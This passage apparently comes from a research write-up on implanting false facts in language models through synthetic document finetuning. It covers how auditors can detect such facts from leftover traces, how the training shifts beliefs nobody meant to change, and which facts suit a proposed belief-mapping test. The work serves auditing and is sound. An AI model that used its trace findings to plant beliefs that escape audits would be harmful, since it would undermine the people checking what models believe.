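Success on implanted facts might not carry over to a real audit, because SDF leaves traces that can make the facts easier to find. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one, probably because of the wording of the documents. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) could identify the subject of such training from activations on the first few words of unrelated text. In *AuditBench*, models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned the same behaviors from example conversations. These traces could also make an implanted fact easier to find with an open-ended map, since a model that keeps bringing up Roman concrete is more likely to include it.

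SDF can also affect beliefs that nobody meant to change. Sutradhar and Roger found that models with a single implanted fact had become worse at telling whether various things, such as Hogwarts, were real or fictional. Some false alarms in the proposed test might therefore be real beliefs that the training caused, which is another reason to compare each map with one from the copy trained on true documents.

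Synthetic documents also all agree with each other, whereas a model learns about antibiotics and influenza from a mixture of medical advice, mistaken posts and corrections. A belief formed from such a mixture may depend more on how the question is worded, which would make it harder to map. This difference will matter less for anything developers deliberately teach with synthetic documents. Anthropic, for example, uses SDF to train Claude on documents that reflect the principles it wants the model to follow.

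Plausible false facts suit the test best because they came closest to genuine knowledge on the stricter probe. "Antibiotics treat influenza" would be a poor choice because it contradicts basic medicine, and the model might drop it under questioning. Researchers should then repeat the comparison on mistakes that models picked up in ordinary training and act on in many settings, although they would have no complete list of those mistakes to score against.
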